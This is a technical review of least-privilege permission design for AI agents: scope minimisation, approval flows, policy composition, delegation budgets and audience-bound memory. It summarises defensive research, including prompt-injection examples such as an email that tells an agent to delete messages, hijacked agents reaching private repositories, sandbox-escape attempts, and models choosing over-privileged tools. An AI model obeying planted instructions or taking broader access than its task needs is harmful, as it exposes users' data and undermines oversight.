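A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set is smaller. A task can have several minimal sets, each allowing something the others don't. For example, a program can read a BigQuery project's metadata with either of two Google scopes. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods (operations a program can call) across 10 services, including writes. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 565 methods across 27 services, but Google offers it as a read-only credential.

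Xu looked for such cases in Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the permissions that allow each operation. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal set, depending on the type of authorisation. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Xu built the tasks from the companies' own groupings of operations, so these figures don't show how often a working agent faces the choice.

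Counting doesn't always show which set is smallest either. Xu scored the competing sets by the number of operations, writes and services reached, and by the amount of administrative access. Two of these measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of the Graph pairs.

Microsoft also rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings often tie. For example, it rates both `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` at 4. Either permission lets an application list and create OAuth permission grants, but the first reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the second reaches 11.

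### How MiniScope chooses scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a gateway that computes the scopes a plan needs and asks the user to approve them. It uses each service's documentation, which lists the scopes that allow each method, to build a hierarchy:

1. For each scope, collect the methods it allows.
2. Treat a scope as a possible parent of another if it allows all the same methods and at least one more.
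3. Keep the possible parents that allow the fewest methods.

If every method in the hierarchy has only one path of successively broader scopes above it, it is enough to find the narrowest scope that allows each method in the plan and combine the results. But in Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have several paths.

Suppose a service has these three scopes, and the plan needs methods *a* and *b*:

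| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *S*₁ | *a*, *c* | 2 |
| *S*₂ | *b*, *d* | 2 |
| *S*₃ | *a*, *b*, *e* | 3 |

The narrowest scope for method *a* is *S*₁ and the narrowest for method *b* is *S*₂. Choosing a scope for each method separately therefore gives a total breadth of 4, while *S*₃ alone covers both methods with a breadth of 3.

MiniScope finds the cheaper answer with an integer program, a standard way to minimise a total when the variables must be whole numbers. Each scope *v* has a variable *x*ᵥ, which is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. For each call *i* in the plan, *S*ᵢ is the set of scopes that allow it:

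```
minimise    Σ cost(v) · x_v     over all scopes v
subject to  Σ x_v ≥ 1           for each call i, over the scopes v
                                where subtree(v) ∩ S_i is not empty
            x_v = 0 or 1
```

The weight of a scope is the number of methods it allows. Its subtree is the scope plus everything below it in the hierarchy. The constraint requires at least one selected scope to cover each call. For the example, the program minimises 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, with *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 1 for method *a* and *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 1 for method *b*. The best solution selects only *S*₃.

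### What the cost formula leaves out

*S*₃ has a lower cost than the other choice, but it isn't smaller under Xu's definition because it allows *e* and the other choice doesn't. If *e* deletes a mailbox while *c* and *d* only read settings, most users would prefer the other choice, even though its cost is 4. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the cost model and treat finding a better one as a separate problem.

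Adding up costs can also select a set that really is larger. Here is an invented case with different scopes, where the plan again needs *a* and *b*:

- *S*₁ allows *a*, *x* and *y*.
- *S*₂ allows *b*, *x* and *y*.
- *S*₃ allows *a*, *b*, *x*, *y* and *z*.

| Choice | Sum of the costs | Distinct methods |
|---|---|---|
| *S*₁ and *S*₂ | 6 | 4 |
| *S*₃ | 5 | 5 |

The formula counts *x* and *y* twice for the first two scopes, so it favours *S*₃, which allows everything they do and also *z*. This example is illustrative, and Zhu and colleagues don't report such a case in a real service. A developer could avoid the problem by giving each method its own variable, which becomes 1 if any selected scope allows the method, and minimising the sum of those variables.

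A count of methods also doesn't capture which resources a scope gives access to. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events on all of a user's calendars and another for reading events only on calendars the user owns. The scope for owned calendars allows more methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. MiniScope also treats the scope for owned calendars as equivalent to the one for public calendars because both allow the same methods, even though a user might care a great deal whether an agent reads public or private events.

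*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this to the design of scopes, which cover a type of operation rather than the specific operation and arguments a task requires. For example, `gmail.send` does not limit recipients. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MiniScope could read the arguments in a plan and limit a Slack message to one channel or person. They left this out of the basic design because users asked to approve every detail may stop reading the requests.

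MiniScope finds permissions for each service separately, so it misses part of what a scope such as `cloud-platform.read-only` allows. A calculation for BigQuery alone wouldn't count the methods that the scope allows in 26 other services. MiniScope also ignores how permissions combine across services. Permission to query salaries gets the same weight whether or not the assistant can send mail outside the company, although with both permissions it could move data from one service to the other.

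### Approval by session

An agent starts with no permissions. It submits a plan, MiniScope computes the scopes that are missing, and the user chooses one of four answers:

- **Always allow** applies to all future sessions.
- **Allow this session** lasts until the current session ends.
- **Allow once** covers only the current operation.
- **Don't allow** refuses the scope.

At the start of a session, MiniScope copies the user's permanent permissions into a temporary record. It adds any new approvals to this record, which it discards when the session ends. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the record and attaches the user's real credential if the call passes. The agent therefore can't submit a harmless plan and then use the credential for something else.

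Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email about an event containing an instruction to delete the message after replying. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail, and the user can refuse. If the user had already approved full access, MiniScope would allow the deletion without a prompt.

When a plan grows, MiniScope keeps the scopes the agent already has by fixing their variables at 1, then finds the addition with the lowest weight. The resulting total can be higher than if everything were planned at once. In the first worked example, an agent that needs only *a* at the start receives *S*₁. If it later needs *b*, the lowest-weight addition is *S*₂, which brings the total to 4, while planning for both at once gives 3. This problem seems to be uncommon in Google's services. Xu found that acquiring scopes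 step by step reached the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 workflows.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt a user. Confirmation rates ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's habits. A language model playing a security-conscious user had to confirm about a quarter as often as it would have if each method needed separate approval.

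### Results on ten applications

The hierarchies that MiniScope built differ a lot between applications:

| Application | Methods | Scopes | Maximum height | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 79 | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Google Calendar | 37 | 17 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Google Drive | 58 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Google Storage | 81 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Slack | 247 | 84 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Dropbox | 120 | 13 | 1 | 1.0 |
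| Outlook | 44 | 8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Outlook Calendar | 51 | 7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Notion | 32 | 7 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Zoom | 184 | 47 | 2 | 1.2 |

Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive have deep hierarchies with broad scopes at the top. Slack, Dropbox and Zoom mostly have separate, narrow scopes, which leave little to optimise because usually only one scope allows a given method.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with five language models on synthetic requests. Each model received the plan and the full table of scopes and methods, and had to choose the smallest sufficient set of scopes. The three proprietary models matched MiniScope's solution 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models 20% to 34%. The proprietary models rarely chose too little access. They did much worse on deep hierarchies, where more than 40% of their answers could be wrong even for a single method.

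The models also had more trouble with plans that involved several applications. For those, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. These comparisons use MiniScope's own cost formula as the standard, so in the hypothetical example above, a model that chose *S*₁ and *S*₂ would count as over-privileged despite allowing fewer methods.

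Newer models do better when they have a list of options. Xu asked six frontier models to choose between minimal and larger permission sets, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. A set is minimal here if no other option allows only part of what it allows, but it can still compare badly with other options by count. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option matched or beat the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures.

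Models from 2026 still make both kinds of mistake when they aren't given a list of permission sets to compare. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reviews AuthBench, a benchmark in which frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need. It also reports that *FORTIS* (2026) found substantial over-privilege when it tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on ordinary documentation with no privilege labels.

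MiniScope can also check permissions companies have already chosen. Zhu and colleagues found excess access in six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined, which link the assistants to outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, but its tools needed only 32. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting mail, although the interface described the connector as read-only. ChatGPT's Notion connector requested access to 32 methods and needed 13. Claude's Gmail and Google Calendar connectors requested nothing extra, but its Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. These results date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

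The computation adds little delay. Zhu and colleagues report 1% to 6% more running time in their evaluation, but 1% to 7% in their introduction. For tasks across several applications, an agent took 4.91 seconds without MiniScope, 5.23 seconds with it and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. These times exclude any wait for the user's approval.

### Removing permissions one at a time

MiniScope needs a table of scopes and methods, which many tools don't have. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments instead. It studies rule files, which tell coding agents how to work in a software project and request permissions for them. An attacker may have altered these files. Aletheia removes one requested permission, runs the task again in a restricted environment, and checks whether the output still passes its tests. If it does, the task didn't need that permission.

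Removing permissions one at a time finds those that contribute nothing, but it may not find the smallest set. In the first worked example, an agent with *S*₁ and *S*₂ fails if it loses either one, so both appear necessary, even though *S*₃ alone would be enough and would grant less access. The result also applies only to the tested run. A permission the agent needs once a month, to handle an unusual error, would look unnecessary in a test on any other day.

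### A minimal set for an intrusive plan

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. Suppose the staffing assistant plans to export the whole staff table, copy it into a new spreadsheet and total the salaries there. The assistant then needs permission to export records and create files, and MiniScope can't remove either permission without breaking the plan. A query that returns only the total for each team would need neither permission, and the individual salaries would stay in the database.

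Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to consider permissions when it chooses a plan. For a goal *g*, let Π_q(*g*) be the plans that meet quality standard *q*, and let *G* be the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions, *A*(π), all fall within the grant:

```
π ∈ Π_q(g)   such that   A(π) ⊆ G
```

If several plans qualify, the agent should compare how much access each needs, how much data it discloses, its running cost and the effort it requires from the user. If no plan qualifies, the agent can propose a specific addition to the grant, offer a reduced result or ask what the user wants. When plans expose different kinds of data, Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the options with their tradeoffs instead of putting them in a single ranking.

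An agent may need to explore before it knows which plans are possible. The staffing assistant can't tell whether a grouped query will work until it knows how the table is organised. Zhou and Zhang suggest first approving limited exploration, such as reading the column names, and then deciding on the remaining permissions. They also describe Prudentia, a system that uses policies and labels on data to guide planning so that the agent needs fewer approvals.

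### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose an approach called elastic least privilege. An agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires after a fixed time and uses part of a budget that refills gradually. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, sees how much of the budget each permission would use. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions regardless of the budget.

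The cost per minute of borrowed permissions is:

```
cost = s × Σ (h × w)     over all borrowed permissions
```

- *w* is the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes repeated requests.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

In the main example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. The value of *s* is 1.5 for a session with one of these properties and 3 for a session with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. A session keeps each property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, since the agent may remember what it read.

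Suppose an agent that has read public issues on GitHub needs to fix a failing build in a public repository. Permission to read the code adds 1.5 units a minute to the plan's score, and permission to read and write it adds 12. If the agent borrows both permissions for 20 minutes, the plan scores 240. If it reads for 6 minutes to find the fault and then borrows write access for 6 minutes, the plan scores 93, including 12 units for the repeated request. Two plans with the same permissions can therefore have very different scores, which a count of methods wouldn't show.

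The ceiling and the budget hold whatever the model does, as long as every route to a resource goes through the system that issues credentials and the tools are labelled correctly. Tools that keep their own credentials would break this guarantee. The budget limits how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long, but it doesn't directly limit the damage. In a simulated attack, a hijacked agent gained access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and only the ceiling stopped it from publishing their contents. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the simulation doesn't show how well the design would work in practice.

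Whether planners would respond to the costs is a separate question. The proposal's figure for how often agents choose overly powerful tools comes from Yang and colleagues' test of eleven models, and the rates depend on the test conditions. When Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios for their experiment with privilege labels, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of premature use of broad tools fell from 55.9% in the original study to 12.9%. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate fell from 31.8% to 18.6%, while Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 33.3% to 38.4%.

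That experiment is also the first test of whether visible costs change an agent's choices. Labels with irrelevant information in the same format didn't reduce the use of broad tools on any of the eight models, so the privilege labels didn't work just by adding text. On Qwen3.5-397B, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of broad tools: the share of scenarios in which the model turned to one only after trying every narrow tool rose by 15.1 percentage points. The labels showed fixed costs, and the agents had no budget. No one has yet run an experiment with an enforced budget and costs that depend on what the agent already holds.

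Training can change a model's choices more than a label does. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for completing tasks with narrow tools and penalised early use of broad ones, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%. General safety training was less useful. It made models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it raised the rate of over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7% in one of the two models tested.

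### Predicting permissions from the task

A company can also decide on the permissions before the agent makes a plan. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a design in which a small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The agent receives a predicted permission only if its department's role includes it and no rule prohibits the combination. A hijacked agent can't get more permissions by changing its plan, but an attacker who can alter the task description may be able to expand them.

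Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from a fictional company and tested it on another 100. Noyan then measured how much access each control removed compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, counting riskier permissions for more. Department roles alone removed 27.9%, and roles combined with the model removed 84.4%. In this dataset, at least, scoping by task removed far more access than scoping by role.

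The measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the configuration that scored 84.4%, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks need, should be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

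At the thresholds used for the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, omitted needed permissions less often than Noyan's model (in 11% of tasks versus 21%) but granted unnecessary ones more often (42% versus 23%).

Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions had no effect when the model was working, because the model never granted a prohibited pair. When Noyan removed the model and applied the rules to department roles alone, the rules cut the risk-weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a prohibited pair, but the role also included the other.

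Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. The `database_read permission` accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess access because it covers both harmless and confidential records, and Noyan suggests splitting it by data sensitivity. Replacing the model's decision on external email with a fixed list of allowed cases reduced the share of tasks that lacked a permission they needed from 21% to 18% and raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940.

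## Narrowing authority as tools, users and agents are added

Permissions that fit a task at the start may stop fitting it later. The staffing assistant may need another tool, pass part of the work to a second agent, or answer a question in a channel that several people read. Most designs published in 2026 handle these changes by combining policies so that the result takes the stricter value of every setting. Authority can then shrink at each step but never grow, a property called monotone narrowing.

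### From macaroons to agent policies

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, apply this rule to tokens. A holder can add conditions, called caveats, before passing the token on. If the mail service accepted macaroons, the staffing grant could work like this:

1. The mail service issues a token for sending mail and signs it with a secret key.
2. The director adds the caveat "only to Lena Ortiz". The old signature serves as the key for a new signature that covers the caveat and replaces the old one.
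3. The assistant adds "before 6 p.m." in the same way and passes the token to a mail agent.
4. The mail service uses its secret key to recompute the signatures in order, then checks both caveats.

The mail agent can add caveats to the token but can't remove any, because removing one requires an earlier signature that the token no longer contains. However, anyone who kept a copy of the token from before a caveat was added can still use that copy.

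In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) describes a design for chains of agents in which an agent has only the unexpired permissions that everyone in its chain of delegation holds. Tallam calls the macaroon, a credential that carries its own limits to the service, the design's "most direct intellectual ancestor". In Tallam's design, a central component computes the limits instead, so that a policy can refer to anyone in the chain. Sharma and Shah (2026) set the same basic condition in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, where an agent cannot pass on authority beyond what it received.

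### An algebra of stricter values

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give the rule a precise form. A policy state has seven parts. The table shows when state 2 is at least as strict as state 1, and what the composition operator ⊗ does with each part:

| Part | What it holds | State 2 is at least as strict if | State 1 ⊗ state 2 |
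|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | A security profile, from Low to Very High | *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ | The higher profile |
| *T* | Tools the agent may run | *T*₂ ⊆ *T*₁ | *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ |
| Θ | Memory and data it may use | Θ₂ ⊆ Θ₁ | Θ₁ ∩ Θ₂ |
| *B* | Remaining budget | *B*₂ ≤ *B*₁ | The smaller budget |
| *Q* | Rules on saving usable work before the budget runs out | *Q*₁ ≤ *Q*₂ | The stricter rules |
| *h* | Whether a person must approve (1) or not (0) | *h*₁ ≤ *h*₂ | 1 if either is 1 |
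| *E* | Evidence the system must record | *E*₁ ⊆ *E*₂ | *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ |

One state is at least as strict as another only if each of its seven parts is at least as strict. In one of Tripathi and colleagues' test cases, a planning agent with a High profile may search and write. It calls a worker with a Low profile that may search, write and send email. During that call, the worker runs under the High profile and can't send email. A higher profile only adds safeguards, so it never gives the worker access to more tools or files.

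The main theorem is that ⊗ gives the least upper bound of two states, where "upper" means stricter. In other words, the result is at least as strict as both inputs, and it is no stricter than it has to be. The proof takes one part at a time:

1. *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ lies inside both *T*₁ and *T*₂, the smaller budget exceeds neither budget, and *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ contains both sets of evidence. The other parts work the same way, so the result is at least as strict as each input.
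2. Now take any state *s* that is at least as strict as both inputs. Its tools lie in *T*₁ and in *T*₂, so they lie in *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂. Its budget exceeds neither *B*₁ nor *B*₂, so it doesn't exceed the smaller one. The other parts follow in the same way, so *s* is at least as strict as the result.

The operator also produces the same result however the policies are ordered or grouped, and composing a policy with itself leaves it unchanged. An administrator therefore doesn't have to decide whether the platform's policy or the team's comes first.

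Tripathi and colleagues tested a runtime built on the algebra with 1,936 actions, 842 of them unsafe. They compared it with a system that checked only users' roles and lists of allowed tools:

| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions that the system didn't simply allow | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions that the system didn't simply allow | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Delegations that lowered the security profile | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
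| Runs that used up the budget and saved nothing | 18 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Actions with a complete audit record | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time for a check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The 94.8% includes 121 actions that the runtime sent to a person for approval and 58 where it told the agent to save its work first. The runtime refused 73.5% of the unsafe actions outright. An action counted as unsafe if it broke one of the algebra's own rules, several of which the simpler system never checked. The test therefore measures how well the runtime enforces those rules, but gives little evidence of how well the rules would stop a determined attacker.

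Most of the 44 unsafe actions that the runtime allowed involved wrong or missing facts, such as a mislabeled document. The theorem doesn't cover these failures because it assumes that the policy state is accurate. The runtime did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or network restriction, allowing 9 of 43.

### Bans that accumulate

Tripathi and colleagues' policy state can allow reading confidential files and sending external mail, or forbid either one. It has no part for "either, but not both". Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds one. An agent's authorization consists of resources *R*, types of action *A*, classes of data *D*, and forbidden pairs of actions *X*. Two authorizations combine like this:

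```
(R₁ ∩ R₂,  A₁ ∩ A₂,  D₁ ∩ D₂,  X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

As tools, users and agents are added, the agent's set of permissions shrinks and its list of forbidden pairs of actions grows. Suppose the assistant may not combine reading confidential files with external mail, and a worker agent's policy forbids combining reading with deletion. When the assistant calls the worker, both bans apply. The gateway keeps a record of the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair.

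The accumulation has an exception. Whoever starts the session declares the task's intent, and if that declaration explicitly authorises both actions in a banned pair, the ban doesn't apply during the session. The model can't change the declaration later, so a malicious document can't lift a ban this way. But a director who lists "read" and "send external mail" as part of the task could cancel the security office's ban on combining them. A company that wants its own bans to prevail has to control who may write these declarations. Muruaga also allows bans on longer ordered sequences of actions, which a declaration can't lift.

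Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker controlled the model. In 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, the design stopped every attempt to send data or money out, where 75% to 100% had succeeded without it. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that altered records or bookings fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

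These results depend heavily on the list of pairs. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, the full list blocked all 544 attempted data thefts, but removing a single pair let 39.9% of them succeed. The protection also reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed. Across 949 combinations, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval.

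### The Most Restrictive Set algorithm

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe an algorithm from Microsoft that checks a set of tools before a session starts. Every tool has a policy with six parts:

- security controls from a US government catalogue, each set to allow, restrict or deny
- the most sensitive class of data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted
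- whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation
- whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally
- the network zones where it may run
- the longest session it permits

The algorithm then takes four steps, and a failure at any of them rejects the whole set:

1. **Look for contradictions.** One policy may require data to stay inside, for example, while another explicitly permits use on the public internet.
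2. **Resolve the controls.** For each control, the session takes the strictest setting that any tool declares.
3. **Compose the data rules.** The session takes the highest data class among the tools. If any tool's data must stay inside, so must the session's. The algorithm rejects the set if a tool could then send such data out, if a tool can send data out and the class is Confidential or above, or if no network zone suits every tool.
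4. **Apply the denials.** If the set contains a tool that can send data out and the data class is above Public, any boundary or data-flow control set to deny rejects the set.

If the set passes, the session gets the shortest time limit among its tools. The algorithm has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, step 3 also rejects any tool whose own class is below the session's. Taint mode skips that test, so a planning tool for Internal data can be used in a session with Confidential data, and the session keeps the higher class.

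The staffing summary fails in both modes with the policies that Schneider and colleagues publish. Their file-reading and database-query tools are Confidential, but their email tool is Internal, so clearance mode rejects it. Taint mode also rejects it because it can send Confidential data out. The policy has no field for the recipient, so neither mode can account for Lena Ortiz working at the company. As written, step 4 would reject the email tool even if it were the only tool, since it handles Internal data, can send it out and sets a boundary control to deny.

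The company could fix this with a separate tool that can write only to company addresses and has a Confidential, internal-only policy. All three tools would then pass.

### Why the block rates depend on the catalogue

Schneider and colleagues tried the algorithm on 32 tools that share 16 policies. Ten of the tools are ordinary company services, and 22 copy those of a coding agent. They checked every possible combination:

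| Combination | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

In clearance mode, two policies can combine only if they have the same data class. The email policy can't combine with any other. Of the other fifteen policies in the catalogue, six are Confidential, four Internal, three Public and two Restricted. Those groups contain 15, 6, 3 and 1 pairs, which gives the 25 permitted pairs. If the company relabelled the four Internal policies as Confidential, the first two groups would merge into one with 45 pairs, and the block rate would fall from 79.2% to 59.2%. The taint-mode rate wouldn't change, because that mode already lets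 the twelve internal-only policies combine with one another.

Schneider and colleagues say that the rates reflect how the catalogue's policies are distributed across the classes. The rates also weight every combination equally, whether or not any real task would use it, so they don't measure how often the algorithm would block useful work.

### Tools that agree only in pairs

Suppose the file tool may run in network zones A and B, the database tool in B and C, and the mail tool in A and C:

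| Tools | Zones in common |
|---|---|
| File and database | B |
| Database and mail | C |
| File and mail | A |
| All three | None |

Any two of the three tools can share a session, but all three can't. A company that approved tools two at a time would miss this conflict, just as checking linked systems in pairs can miss a loop. The algorithm avoids this by checking the whole set at once.

Schneider and colleagues write that only zones can cause a failure that no pair reveals. Under their own rules, step 4 can also do so in taint mode. Take these three tools:

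- The first handles Public data, can send it out and denies nothing.
- The second handles Internal data, keeps it inside and denies nothing.
- The third handles Public data, keeps it inside and sets a data-flow control to deny.

Step 4 rejects a set only if it has a way to send data out, data above Public and a denial. Any two of these tools meet at most two of those conditions, so every pair passes, but the full set meets all three and fails. This never happens with the published catalogue because every policy in it that can send data out also includes a denial.

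### What a missing entry means

If a tool's policy doesn't mention a control, the algorithm assumes the tool sets no requirement for it. This is sensible when another tool supplies the missing rule. In taint mode, for example, a planning tool with no least-privilege control can join a session with a database tool that has one, and the control then covers the whole session. But if every developer forgets the same control, the session has no rule for it, and the algorithm reports no problem.

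A tool with an unset list of zones may run anywhere, so a developer who forgets to fill in the list gives the tool the widest possible setting. The software must also avoid treating an empty list as "no limit", as can happen in Kubernetes, or tools with no zone in common could run in any zone.

A safer design would require every policy to give a value for every field, with "any zone" as an explicit choice. Reviewers could then search for the permissive settings.

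### When narrowing leaves nothing to work with

Intersecting permissions works well when one agent delegates to another. For example, if the assistant has all three tools for the staffing summary and calls a database agent that has only the query tool, the database agent keeps the query tool and gains no others.

Like conjunction, Tripathi and colleagues' operator and Muruaga's both leave the assistant with no usable permissions when the policies cover separate services, such as the document service and the database. A company still has to add the services' policies together before applying the director's grant.

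The order in which agents call each other also matters. Suppose the assistant calls the database agent, which then calls a mail agent to send the result. The tools available at the end of that chain are:

```
{read, query, send} ∩ {query} ∩ {send} = ∅
```

Tripathi and colleagues' runtime denies an action if the chain lacks a tool that the action needs, so the summary would never be sent. If the assistant calls both agents itself, each agent keeps the tool it needs, but the salary figures pass through the assistant.

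The Most Restrictive Set algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it never intersects the tools themselves, but it can let an agent's authority grow. If the company adds the database tool to a session that could only read files, every control stays as strict or becomes stricter, yet the agent can now read salaries. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a reviewer need only assess what a new tool contributes. That review has to include what the tool lets the agent do, since stricter controls don't keep the session within the grant.

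A common objection to all these designs is that a policy that can only tighten will eventually stop the agent from working. Tripathi and colleagues' theorem partly addresses this by guaranteeing that composition adds no restriction beyond those already in the inputs, though this doesn't help if one of the inputs was already too strict.

Schneider and colleagues reply that the two kinds of error have different consequences. When the algorithm blocks a legitimate set of tools, somebody notices, and the error message shows which control was responsible, so the policy's owner can correct the mistake, but nobody can undo a leak. They also suggest splitting a long workflow into shorter sessions with fewer tools.

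Their argument is convincing for irreversible actions, but weaker for a task that only reads data and reports back to the same person. Splitting the work across sessions also creates a new risk. If one session totals the salaries and a second emails the result, the second starts as Public unless somebody passes along the data's class. Muruaga's design has the same limit because its record of past actions covers only one session. In one test, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded for this reason.

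### One answer, several readers

South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data, but some people in the channel are not. Because the agent uses the officer's permissions, it can reveal salaries to everyone there. OAuth has no standard way to limit the agent to data that every member is allowed to see.

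In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) proposes limiting an agent, before it retrieves anything, to the permissions shared by everyone who will read its answer. The agent's credential then can't reach data that some of those readers aren't allowed to see, such as salaries, so the agent can't leak it to them. Kolhe works at Okta, which sells access-management products, and reports no test of the proposal.

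The intersection is too strict for the staffing summary. The director wants Lena Ortiz to have the salary totals for each team, but she may not have access to individual salaries. An agent limited to what she can read couldn't compute the totals. Somebody has to be able to approve a result for readers who aren't allowed to see the data behind it.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies the rule to an agent's memory. Each item records its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use an item in a conversation only if everyone now present belongs to that audience:

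```
current readers ⊆ the item's audience
```

If the agent can't tell who is present, it uses only public items. Here is how the rule would treat three items in the assistant's memory:

| Item and its audience | Director and Lena | Director, Lena and a contractor | Unknown readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project dates (all three) | Use | Use | Leave out |
| Salary totals (director and Lena) | Use | Leave out | Leave out |
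| Office address (public) | Use | Use | Use |

A follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), extends the rule to information that an agent derives from several items. A summary that mixes the project dates with the salary totals gets the intersection of their audiences, so only the director and Lena Ortiz may see it. An explicit grant can add another audience for one item. This solves the problem with the staffing summary because individual salaries stay private to the director, who approves the totals for Lena Ortiz.

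The system checks each approved audience separately and never merges them. Suppose an item's approved audience is the director and Lena Ortiz, and a grant adds a second audience of the director and a colleague named Sam. Lena and Sam may each see the item in a conversation with only the director. If all three are in one conversation, the agent leaves the item out because neither approved audience includes all of them. Liu accepts such overblocking in an earlier paper, because working out who else already knows a fact would require inferences from its content.

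Liu tested the extended rule on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. The two main versions of the system assembled 200,000 contexts for the model, and none contained a forbidden item. Ordinary retrieval, which ignores audiences, included forbidden items in 82% of its contexts. A correct membership test guarantees that forbidden items are excluded, so the rule's effect on useful memories is more informative. The rule raised the share of relevant, permitted items among the top five results by 0.30, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

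Kolhe's and Liu's rules can give different results. Suppose a new finance manager has full access to the salary table but wasn't present when the agent obtained the totals. Kolhe's rule lets the manager see them, while Liu's requires a new grant. Both rules check who is reading only when the agent answers, so they don't cover somebody who joins the channel a week later and scrolls back through the messages.

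### Two agents and one purchase

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item. It calls two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both obey their own limits, but together they can buy two items. Taking the smaller budget at each delegation doesn't prevent this, because each purchasing agent still gets a budget of one. A macaroon with the caveat "one item only" doesn't prevent it either, because the service can't tell from one copy whether someone has already used another.

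Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a conservation rule. Let *B* be the parent's remaining budget, *b*₀ the part it keeps, and *b*ⱼ the part it reserves for agent *j*:

```
b₀ + Σ bⱼ ≤ B        over all agents j that the parent has called
```

With *B* = 1, the parent can keep the item or reserve it for one agent, but it can't give both agents a purchase. If every agent follows the rule when it delegates further, no branch of the work can have more budget than its parent had.

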